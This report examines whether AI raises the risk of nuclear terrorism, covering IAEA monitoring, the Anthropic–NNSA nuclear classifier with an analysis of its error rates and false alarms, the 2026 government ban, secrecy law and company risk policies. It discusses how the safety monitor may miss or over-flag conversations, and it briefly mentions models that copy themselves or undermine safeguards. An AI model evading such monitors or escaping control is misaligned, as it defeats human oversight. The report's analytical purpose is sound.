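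How much a new stock adds to the danger depends on how well the state guards it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing enough for a bomb. The combined risk is then about 22 in 10,000. Two more countries with equally good security would raise it to 24. If those two were each five times as likely as the others to lose material, it would rise to 32, an increase of almost half. But a government with a small, secret and very valuable stock might guard it unusually well.

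Outsiders can lose track of a state's nuclear material without AI being involved, as they did in Iran. A year after the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, experts in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) said that inspectors still had to find the country's highly enriched uranium and rebuild their "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material has been. Until they do, a theft would be harder to rule out.

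### What can AI do for the defenders?

Much of the work of preventing nuclear terrorism is searching large amounts of information for something unusual. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 checks on the ground in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, acquired more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals. Software that picks out the few images a person needs to see could save inspectors a great deal of time.

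Allison and Herzog report that the IAEA already uses AI in remote monitoring and inspections, where automated analysis of images and video can flag anomalies. Finding undeclared facilities is harder. Researchers have had some early success combining AI with thermal satellite images, but software still has trouble finding a nuclear site on its own when a government has disguised it.

Public information can help here too. Shaw and colleagues describe how a team led by nuclear specialist Jeffrey Lewis studied a North Korean propaganda video that showed the inside of a factory for missile launch vehicles. The team made a three-dimensional model of the building from details such as its windows, then compared it with satellite images, defectors' accounts and other public sources until they found two buildings that matched. The work required skilled people, but Shaw and colleagues think that language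 models and other software might one day do parts of it. Participants in the 2025 workshops were most worried about this ability to draw conclusions from scattered public information, which can expose a weakly guarded site as well as a secret weapons factory.

AI may also help detect illicit nuclear trade. In 2019 and 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, a research organisation, used machine learning to search trade data for companies that might be dealing illegally in nuclear goods. The method found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and individuals as earlier manual work, and helped produce 50 new leads from a set of more than 4 million records. These are the initiative's own figures, and Shaw and colleagues don't say how many of the 50 leads turned out to be real cases. The project looked at commercial trade, which often leaves paperwork, but someone smuggling a small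 amount of stolen uranium may leave none.

False alarms are a problem in any search for something so rare. Suppose that 100 of 4 million transactions are illegal, and that a program catches 90% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 illegal transactions and about 4,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 45 would be genuine. The program would still save its users from checking nearly 4 million records, but it could not replace the investigators. A nuclear site that used a similar program on its staff would mostly be investigating innocent people.

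Even so, American specialists want AI's help with insider threats. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the views of 15 experts from four US national laboratories, collected for an office of the NNSA that works on nuclear security abroad. The experts' main priorities for AI were monitoring sites, defending the sites' computers and detecting insider threats. Several put insiders first, and one called them "one of the most severe concerns to nuclear security globally". The experts cited the 2014 sabotage of the Belgian reactor Doel 4 as a sign that existing methods of detecting insiders fall short.

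The experts were less sure about language models. Some thought these could summarise documents, invent realistic scenarios for training exercises, or look for signs of trouble in emails and computer logs. One saw "no clear use case" for them. Several worried that models could make up facts, which could have serious consequences in a security system. They wanted AI to inform human decisions, not act on its own. These were opinions about what might work, and Baweja and colleagues report no test of whether AI makes a nuclear site safer.

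Attackers can often adopt a new tool faster than defenders. A criminal can try a new model the day it comes out, but Allison and Herzog warn that promising software may sit unused for years while inspectors test it and governments argue over sovereignty and commercial secrets. Defenders do have the advantage of knowing how their sites really work, while an outsider using a model has to guess from public documents. To preserve that advantage, Case Lackner and Kara suggest that governments may have to reconsider how much they publish about nuclear facilities. Publishing less would require no new technology, but it would make it harder for people living nearby to judge whether the facilities are safe.

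## What safeguards exist, and do they work?

Guards and inspectors can keep nuclear material away from a terrorist group whether or not the group uses AI. AI companies can also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and can watch for conversations that look like part of a weapons project. The best-documented AI safeguard against nuclear misuse is a classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA announced in August 2025. It did well in a small test, but the published results include little evidence of how it performs with ordinary users.

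Only governments can test a model against nuclear secrets, and they can also pass laws that hold companies responsible. In the United States, a dispute unrelated to terrorism put the secret testing in doubt in 2026.

### How did Anthropic and the NNSA build the classifier?

A nuclear classifier has to pick out the few people who want to build a weapon from the many who are studying reactors, medicine or arms control. Much of the physics is the same, so a filter that only looked for words like "uranium" couldn't tell the two groups apart. A stricter filter may catch more dangerous conversations, but it can also stop engineering students from getting help with their coursework.

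Anthropic knew how to build a filter but needed the NNSA's knowledge of which subjects ought to cause concern. Anthropic found sharing information harder than the technical work, because the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After NNSA staff had spent a year testing Claude, the agency gave the company a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it.

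Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This let the two work together without the agency revealing classified information or the company handing over customers' conversations.

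Anthropic then began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an "experimental addition" to its other safeguards. It described this as monitoring and did not say whether a flag stops Claude from answering. If it doesn't, the company may be alerted only after the user has read the answer, though it might still be able to close the account or contact the authorities before the user could act on it.

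The company also promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, a spokesperson said other companies could easily use the tool. The arrangement was voluntary, so they did not have to.

### What can 300 made-up prompts show?

In Anthropic's test, the classifier labeled 96.2% of queries correctly. It detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and did not flag any harmless ones. The company took this to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical and research discussions.

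A classifier can label a harmful conversation harmless (a missed detection) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first confused the two, describing the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, then corrected this to harmful ones labelled harmless.

Anthropic's announcement did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but one can work out the proportions from the percentages. Since there were no false positives, all the mistakes must have been missed detections. The classifier got 3.8% of all the labels wrong, and it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so:

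*share of prompts that were harmful = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%*

FedScoop reports more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the harmful ones.

A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the classifier would wrongly flag 3.7% of harmless conversations in the long run. It would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about one time in twenty:

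*(1 − 0.037)^80 ≈ 0.05*

The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. A classifier with a 1% rate would produce no false positives on the same test 45% of the time. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false positive to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

The detection rate is uncertain too. With about 220 harmful prompts, the margin of error gives a range of roughly 91 to 97%. This range accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. It would apply to real conversations only if they resembled the test prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the test consisted of clear examples while its actual traffic was "more complex and surprising".

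The classifier's test scores may also overstate how well it works. Anthropic revised the classifier after seeing its results, then tested it again, but did not say whether the final test used new prompts. If that test reused prompts from earlier rounds, the scores would be inflated. The test prompts also came from the same partnership that produced the list of risk indicators. If the list omitted a warning sign, the prompts may well have omitted it too, and the classifier could score highly without having to detect it.

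The overall accuracy of 96.2%, which appeared in most of the headlines and summaries, is the least useful of the three figures because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but probably almost none of the nuclear conversations on a public chatbot are. If ten conversations in a million were harmful, a program that labelled everything harmless would be more than 99.99% accurate despite missing all ten.

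### False alarms in a million conversations

As with illegal nuclear trade, harmful conversations are so rare that even a good classifier may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and that ten of these are concerning. Suppose also that the classifier detects 94.8% of the concerning ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which the test cannot rule out. Then:

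*real alarms = 10 × 0.948 ≈ 9.5*

*false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000*

Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. The table shows how this depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 106 |
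| 0.01% | 100 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 12 |

All four rates are consistent with a perfect score on 80 harmless prompts. At the rate in the bottom row, a few people could read every flagged conversation in a day or two. At the rate in the top row, they would need much longer and might get so used to false alarms that they missed a real one.

Anthropic's classifier did produce false alarms once it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Such errors are hard to test for in advance because nobody knows what will be in the news, and they may come in bursts when many people start asking about the same thing.

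To deal with this problem, the company added a second review, which it calls hierarchical summarisation. It covers several flagged conversations together, and the extra context made it clear that people were discussing current events. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the second review dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. The 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100, and the nine or ten real ones to eight or nine. About one in 13 of the remaining alarms would be real, and there would be few enough that people could reasonably check them all.

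The second review would lower the share of concerning conversations that the whole system catches from 95% to 85%. It also could not recover a conversation that the classifier had missed, because it covers only flagged ones. The two stages might make the same mistakes on ambiguous conversations, such as one with a physics student who asks unusually detailed questions. Anthropic said the review had correctly cleared the conversations about the news but did not publish an error rate for it.

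Monitoring has a large advantage against a group trying to build a bomb, because the group would probably need to ask many questions over many months. Suppose the classifier checks only one conversation in ten, chosen at random, and catches 94.8% of the concerning ones it checks. It would flag a single concerning conversation about 9% of the time, but if a group had twenty such conversations, the chance of at least one flag would be 86%. The real chance would be lower, because a classifier that misjudged a group's first conversation would be more likely to misjudge the next. Still, any chance of being noticed matters to people who depend on secrecy, and some might avoid asking at all.

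Anthropic gave one example of the classifier working in real use. It flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own staff, who were routinely testing Claude and did not know that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the original test because nobody had written the prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic did not say how many such prompts the classifier flagged or missed, and professional testers may not write like terrorists. The company did not report catching a real attempt to develop a weapon, which could mean that there were none.

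Open-weight models fall outside filters of this kind, because whoever runs such a model on their own computers decides whether to monitor it.

### Is there anything for the classifier to protect?

The *Wired* article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reported the views of two of the critics who doubted whether Claude had any dangerous nuclear knowledge in the first place.

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of AI companies. In the institute's summary, she regards Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater" (security theater makes people feel safer without protecting them). She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and a filter to stop it doing so is pointless.

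She also told Gault that testing such a model would prove little. If the NNSA questioned Claude and got nothing sensitive out of it, that might be because Claude had never learned anything sensitive rather than because the agency asked all the right questions. She thought it was unscientific to assume that a model would develop nuclear abilities without further training on the subject.

Khlaaf is right that a model cannot repeat a secret document it has never seen. But people can sometimes work out secrets from public information, as the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did. A model might do the same, and models have become much better since 2025 at solving problems whose answers nobody had written down. A model might also provide uplift without any secrets, by helping people understand published physics. Khlaaf's argument is stronger for tacit knowledge, much of which has never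 been in any text a model could learn from.

Her criticism also raises a problem for the list of risk indicators, which Anthropic says drew on the NNSA's experience of testing Claude. If the tested models contained little relevant information, the tests would have shown little about what a more capable model might reveal. However, the agency's specialists presumably also used their own knowledge of how weapons work, which does not depend on Claude's abilities.

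Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was less dismissive. He did not find current models very worrying, but he thought the danger deserved attention because nobody knows what models will be able to do in five years. He complained that Anthropic should have explained in more detail what it was afraid of. He added that classification forces the public to place a lot of trust in the people who decide what the secret material contains.

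Anthropic could answer the complaint about detail without revealing any secrets by saying whether the prompts imitated governments, terrorist groups or individuals. Its announcement refers to "nuclear proliferation risks" and "bad actors" but does not specify which kind. A government's weapons engineers would probably ask different questions from a terrorist group's recruits, so a filter that was good at spotting one might be worse at spotting the other. Without that information, readers can't tell how far the 94.8% figure applies to terrorists.

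The company replied to the critics that much of its safety work involves building protections before risks arrive, and that the classifier was an example. This reasonably answers the charge that the filter is unnecessary today. A filter that costs little and annoys few users could be worth having even if there is only a small chance that a later model will be dangerous. The reply is weaker against the charge that the filter might not work. A classifier designed around people's conversations with Claude in 2025 might miss dangerous conversations with a much more capable model, unless someone with access to nuclear secrets keeps it up to date.

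### What happened to the secret testing?

In October 2024, a US government memorandum called for AI safety tests in classified settings, as Axios noted. The NNSA had begun such tests on Claude six months earlier. But the testing depended on good relations between the government and Anthropic, and these broke down in early 2026.

The cause was a disagreement over the military's use of Claude. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually applies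 to foreign adversaries.

The order applied to the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory that had run the Nth Country Experiment. The following week, an NNSA spokesperson said that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The statement did not mention the testing. Officials could easily have read the order as covering testing as well as ordinary use, because an agency has to run a model to check whether it is dangerous.

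The ban was in force for only about a month. On 26 March a federal judge in California barred the agencies from enforcing the president's directive or anything they had done in response to it (*Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then announced that it had restored Anthropic to its earlier position (GSA, 2026).

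On 27 August the same judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Her ruling also covered final orders by eight other agencies, including the Department of Energy, to stop using Anthropic's products. A separate case about the Pentagon's restrictions was still pending in a Washington appeals court when she ruled.

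The California ruling removed the ban as an obstacle to the testing, but nothing in the reported ruling requires the NNSA to test Claude, and Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the testing stopped in February or, if it did, whether it has resumed. The government may well still be interested, since Lin noted that officials had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on sensitive uses of its newer Mythos model.

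The ban probably did not switch off the classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems. The greater danger was that the NNSA would stop checking and updating it. A voluntary partnership can produce a safeguard quickly, as this one did, but either side can end it over an unrelated dispute. A law could instead require the most capable models to go through classified testing, whatever the government thinks of the companies that make them.

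### What do the newer AI laws require?

California and the European Union have rules about catastrophic risks from AI, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company meets them. The document is the safety framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act calls for, and a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as one of four kinds of risk OpenAI has to manage, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

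OpenAI defines severe harm to include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An improvised nuclear device exploding in a city would far exceed both figures. A dirty bomb would be less likely to kill 50 people, but cleaning up after it might cost a billion dollars.

OpenAI's framework therefore covers nuclear weapons, but it includes little on how to measure the danger. It sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make a weapon. A model reaches the second tier if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and the examples in the third tier are biological. OpenAI does not say how much nuclear help would move a model up a tier. It says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and that it will keep studying nuclear ones and consulting national security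 officials.

None of the four priority categories in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is nuclear, although the company addresses California's legal requirements in separate documents.

These are two companies' accounts of their own practices, and other developers may read the rules differently. But the accounts suggest that a company required by law to assess nuclear risk can't do so thoroughly without classified information that only a government can provide. If the government doesn't help, the company can meet the requirement by explaining why it thinks the risk is low. That gives outsiders some reasoning to examine, but it doesn't replace a test.

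### Could a chatbot's answer be "born secret"?

A much older US law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, might also apply to AI. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but under the Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that this "born secret" rule covers even someone who works out a weapon design without seeing any classified material. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whose paper on bomb design the government classified in the 1970s, was in roughly this position.

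The law calls such information "restricted data". It is a crime to share it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to commit this crime.

In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had put the article together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. With some apprehension, a judge temporarily blocked publication.

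Zhang and Henderson see an obvious parallel with language models, which also combine information from many public sources. They argue that if a chatbot told a user how to build a nuclear bomb, there is a high chance that a court would treat this as communicating restricted data, even if every fact came from a library. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use a subpoena to examine a model they suspected of revealing secrets.

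The parallel is plausible, but the case is a weak precedent. It was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, and it doesn't bind other courts. The government dropped the case later in 1979 after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban violated freedom of speech. A chatbot's answer to one user also differs from a magazine article that the publisher has read and chosen to print.

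Much would depend on what the company had "reason to believe". In the *Progressive* case, the judge largely assumed that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the article could cause it. Zhang and Henderson think a court might do the same to an AI company, particularly one that had warned about this danger. They quote Anthropic's 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to real risks in cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. Perversely, a company that stayed silent about the dangers might be safer in court than one that discussed them openly. A company that had tried hard to prevent such answers could cite its filters in its defence, but nobody knows how much weight a judge would give them.

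The law could cause particular problems for companies that release open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only those answers would count as restricted data. If anyone can retrieve the information from a published model, Zhang and Henderson suggest that the model itself, or part of it, might count as restricted data from the moment it contained the information. Releasing the model could then break the law, and the company could not recall it afterwards.

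To find out whether its model contained a nuclear secret, a company would have to recognise information that it isn't allowed to see. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. They note that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will later build equally capable models.

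The Atomic Energy Act might also limit what individual states can do. It contains no clause that protects state laws on the same subject, so a court could decide that only the federal government may regulate nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson apply this argument to SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have made AI companies liable for some CBRN disasters. California's later law might be less vulnerable to this argument if it mainly requires companies to describe how they manage such risks.

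Zhang and Henderson end by questioning whether to rely on restricting information at all. Phillips and Morland reconstructed nuclear secrets without AI, and if ordinary people can soon do the same with a model, governments may do better to concentrate on stopping people from using the information. For nuclear weapons, that would mean above all guarding fissile material.

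## Why do some commentators and companies consider the problem minor?

OpenAI and Anthropic both used to treat nuclear weapons, along with biological ones, as one of the main dangers to test their models for. OpenAI has since moved nuclear weapons to a lower category, and Anthropic has dropped them from its thresholds. Both companies accept that a nuclear attack would be a catastrophe, but they and the commentators who agree with them think that AI does little to make one more likely, or that other dangers deserve the effort more.

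### Is uranium all that terrorists lack?

The simplest argument for a low ranking is:

1. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material.
2. A chatbot provides information, and information doesn't provide fissile material.
3. So chatbots add little to the danger of nuclear terrorism.

Bill Joy made an early version of this argument in 2000, when he contrasted nuclear weapons, which require rare raw materials, with technologies that require only knowledge. Anthropic now gives a similar reason for concentrating on chemical and biological weapons. It believes that knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of nuclear and radiological threats, which are limited more by access to materials.

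Nobody can order highly enriched uranium the way they can order DNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that advances in molecular biology have made biological weapons easier to create, especially because materials are easier to get. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

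But the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because help with building raises the overall chance of an attack even if material stays as scarce as before. The premises show only that the increase may be small, and how small depends on how hard the material is to get. In Matthew Bunn's example, where the chances of getting material, building a bomb and delivering it were 20%, 40% and 70%, an AI that made building certain to succeed would add:

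*0.2 × (1 − 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.084*

That is more than 8 percentage points per attempt. If the chance of getting material were one in a thousand, AI would add only about 0.04 percentage points. Anyone reassured by this argument is therefore trusting governments to keep the chance of getting material low.

The second premise is also open to doubt, because information can help people plan a theft or deceive a guard. OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk allows for this by covering help with "access to" a nuclear threat as well as help with developing one. But the published evidence favours the sceptics, since beginners gained no large benefit from the model in the one controlled trial of smuggling plans.

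### Does it matter that the science is public?

The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, and much of the physics behind them has been in libraries for decades. Some people conclude that a chatbot has nothing to add:

1. Anyone can already find the basic science of nuclear weapons.
2. A model that has never seen nuclear secrets can only repeat what is public.
3. So it gives terrorists nothing they couldn't get without it.

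The usual example for the first premise is John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student who designed a bomb from public sources in 1976. Zhang and Henderson quote him describing himself as an "average — or below-average in my case — physics student". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has made an argument close to the second premise, that a model can't reveal nuclear secrets if it was trained without them.

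Even when the facts are public, a model can make them easier to use, which weakens the argument that it has nothing to add. The facts may be scattered across hundreds of documents, some of them wrong and many hard for a newcomer to understand. A model can gather them, explain them and point out a mistake in the user's reasoning. Amodei compares this to technical support, which can guide someone through a process that keeps going wrong even though the manual was always available.

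Amodei has faced the same objection about biology. In 2023, sceptics told his company that all the necessary information was on Google. He replies that this was never true, because some key steps and much of the practical know-how were missing. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes a trial that supports him, in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. But these scores don't measure the chance of success, and Anthropic reports that every participant made critical errors.

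Nobody has published a similar trial of bomb design, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to nuclear weapons. The science has been public for decades and no terrorist has used it to build a bomb, which can support either side. Perhaps terrorists never lacked information. Or perhaps the groups that wanted a bomb couldn't make use of the information, in which case an AI that patiently tutored them might help.

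OpenAI disagrees with part of the sceptics' case. It accepts that basic design information is public, but says that the information and expertise needed for a working weapon are "significant, and classified". That makes the second premise more important, because a user would still lack the missing information unless the model could work it out for itself. If it could, the age of the basic science would not be a reason to consider the problem minor.

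### Do the people who could build a bomb need a chatbot?

Another argument is that a chatbot's help would make little difference to anyone who sought it. A government with its own weapons laboratory already has far more knowledge than any public chatbot can provide. A lone amateur couldn't build a bomb even with a perfect tutor, for lack of money, colleagues and uranium. This argument assumes that everyone seeking help resembles one or the other.

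Gupta and colleagues relied on the first half of this reasoning when they left experts out of their trial. It works well for established nuclear states but less well for a group that has only some of the necessary skills.

Aum Shinrikyo was such a group, with science graduates but no known weapon designers. A model that could fill in for a missing specialist would have been more useful to it than to a government or a person acting alone.

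Anthropic already worries about such groups in biology. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The company fears that a model could let this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A similar nuclear team is easy to imagine, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had only just finished their doctorates. But the biological team, unlike the nuclear one, could probably get what it needed to start work.

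Amodei argues that people with the skill and discipline to cause mass destruction usually have promising careers and little wish to kill anyone. People who do want to kill usually lack the skill, and he fears that AI will give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of an expert. This fear is less convincing for nuclear weapons, because a loner with expertise would still lack material and helpers.

He thinks the best objection to his view is that most disturbed individuals lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI to guide them. He answers that ideologically motivated terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are often willing to spend a long time preparing. That leaves a small number of organised groups as the main nuclear worry, only one or two in 2006 by Bunn's count. If Bunn was right, the argument about who needs a chatbot is wrong about very few groups, though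 they are the ones that matter most.

### Does talk of nuclear bombs serve the AI companies?

Some suspicion of the whole subject comes from asking who benefits. The argument has two parts:

1. A company looks powerful when people believe its product could help build a nuclear bomb, so it has a reason to exaggerate.
2. Time spent on imagined bombs is time not spent on harms that AI is already causing.
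3. So the public should discount the warnings and pay more attention to present harms.

Khlaaf's charge of "security theater" reflects some of this suspicion, but her main objection was technical. The columnist Carl Bialik made a similar complaint about arms experts two decades earlier.

A company's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show how large the risk is, since a warning can be both profitable and true. Companies also have a reason to play a danger down, because they don't have to spend much money testing for a risk they call low. OpenAI and Anthropic have given nuclear weapons a lower place in their policies, and xAI has stopped short of testing for the risk at all. Those choices would be odd if talk of nuclear weapons were such good advertising, although the companies may find that warnings about biology impress people just as much.

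The point about attention is harder to dismiss, because safeguards cost money. Amodei says the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A nuclear classifier that monitors only some conversations should cost less, so it could be worth having even if the danger is remote.

The argument that nuclear terrorism distracts from other AI harms is stronger against making it the centre of public debate about AI than against having a few experts work on it quietly. Legislators and journalists have to choose between subjects, but the government specialists who tested Claude for nuclear risks would probably not otherwise have spent their time on, say, chatbots' effects on teenagers.

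### Can the sceptics all be right?

Some reasons for considering the problem minor depend on opposite views about how hard it is to build a bomb, so they can't simply be combined. Some people stress that the science is already public, which suggests AI adds little but tends to make building a bomb sound easy. Others stress skill and secrecy, which makes it sound very hard but leaves open the possibility that AI could supply some of the missing knowledge.

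The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A group has a 1% chance of getting material and a 50% chance of delivering a finished bomb. Without AI, its chance of building one is 60% if building is easy and 3% if it is hard. With a very capable model, the chance is 60% either way.

| How hard building is without AI | Chance of an attack once the group has material | Chance per attempt, without AI | Chance per attempt, with AI |
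|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 30 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| Hard | 1.5% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |

If building is easy, AI adds nothing, but preventing an attack depends almost entirely on the guards. If building is hard, expert help could make the group twenty times as likely to succeed. Someone who thinks the two views equally plausible should put the chance at about 16 in 10,000 without AI and 30 in 10,000 with it, which is nearly double.

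Anthropic's reason is mainly about materials, while OpenAI's is also about how much expertise a working weapon requires. A better model might supply some of that expertise.

A sceptic can avoid the tension by saying that terrorists lack hands-on skill, which neither libraries nor chatbots can provide. This position is consistent, and the history of state weapons programmes gives it some support. But it depends on chatbots being unable to teach that skill, and they keep improving. In discussing its biological tests, Anthropic says that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, and gives this as one reason it can't be sure how much its models would help a real attacker.

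### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers it tracks to those it is still researching. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all five conditions below. The right-hand column applies these conditions to a terrorist nuclear bomb. OpenAI did not publicly do this.

| Condition | What OpenAI means by it | Does a terrorist nuclear bomb meet it? |
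|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm | Yes, although the path requires fissile material |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Not without classified information |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
| Net new | The same people could not do it, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 | Disputed |
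| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Yes |

A bomb in a city clearly meets the conditions about harm. The doubts are about whether AI adds to the danger and whether OpenAI can measure how much it adds. Either doubt could move the danger down a list, but the risk from AI is low if AI adds nothing, whereas it could be of any size if OpenAI just can't measure it.

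OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the move, described the tracked categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". That suggests the move had as much to do with the state of the tests as with the level of danger. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help building nuclear weapons, and checks that they do. Its safety advisers can also recommend changes when they review research on the subject. But in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI repeated its 2025 explanation almost word for word, which doesn't suggest that it had since found a way to measure the risk.

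The explanation also fits nuclear bombs better than dirty bombs, although OpenAI moved both. The need for fissile material and classified expertise makes a nuclear bomb hard to build, but a dirty bomb requires neither. Gupta and colleagues later found that a model materially helped beginners plan a radiological attack. OpenAI says it will put nuclear research first because nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe, apparently meaning more severe than radiological risks. That priority is sensible, but it doesn't justify no longer tracking dirty bombs, which are easier to make.

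In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted OpenAI's decision to research nuclear and radiological dangers without tracking them, writing "I can live with that." He considers biological weapons "by far the biggest of the four threats" in the CBRN category. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI and is often harsh about AI companies' safety plans, so his agreement is some evidence that the decision wasn't merely convenient for OpenAI.

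However, Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with limiting the new framework to specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure, and he objected when the company stopped tracking whether models could copy themselves and survive on their own. He argued that companies need to track risks "long before they become problems". That principle would also count against neglecting a nuclear danger just because it is hard to test. He seems to have accepted the demotion despite these objections because he thought the subject was still getting its fair share of attention.

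Another response, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also welcomes the research categories as a group, but its author worries about models that undermine their own safeguards and does not comment separately on the nuclear decision.

### Why did Anthropic narrow its thresholds?

Anthropic's policy used to set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states. Such states might benefit more than anyone from nuclear advice, since they have the land and workforce to act on it.

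The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect that July has two thresholds for weapons, and both cover only chemical and biological ones. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

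The policy's list of changes does not mention the removal of nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained the decision in a footnote to its Risk Report, published the same month as the rewrite. It gave its argument about materials there and said the narrower focus was "for the time being". It also said it was working closely with the Department of Energy to make sure it understood the nuclear risks. At the end of that month, the government banned the company's technology, which put the future of this work in doubt.

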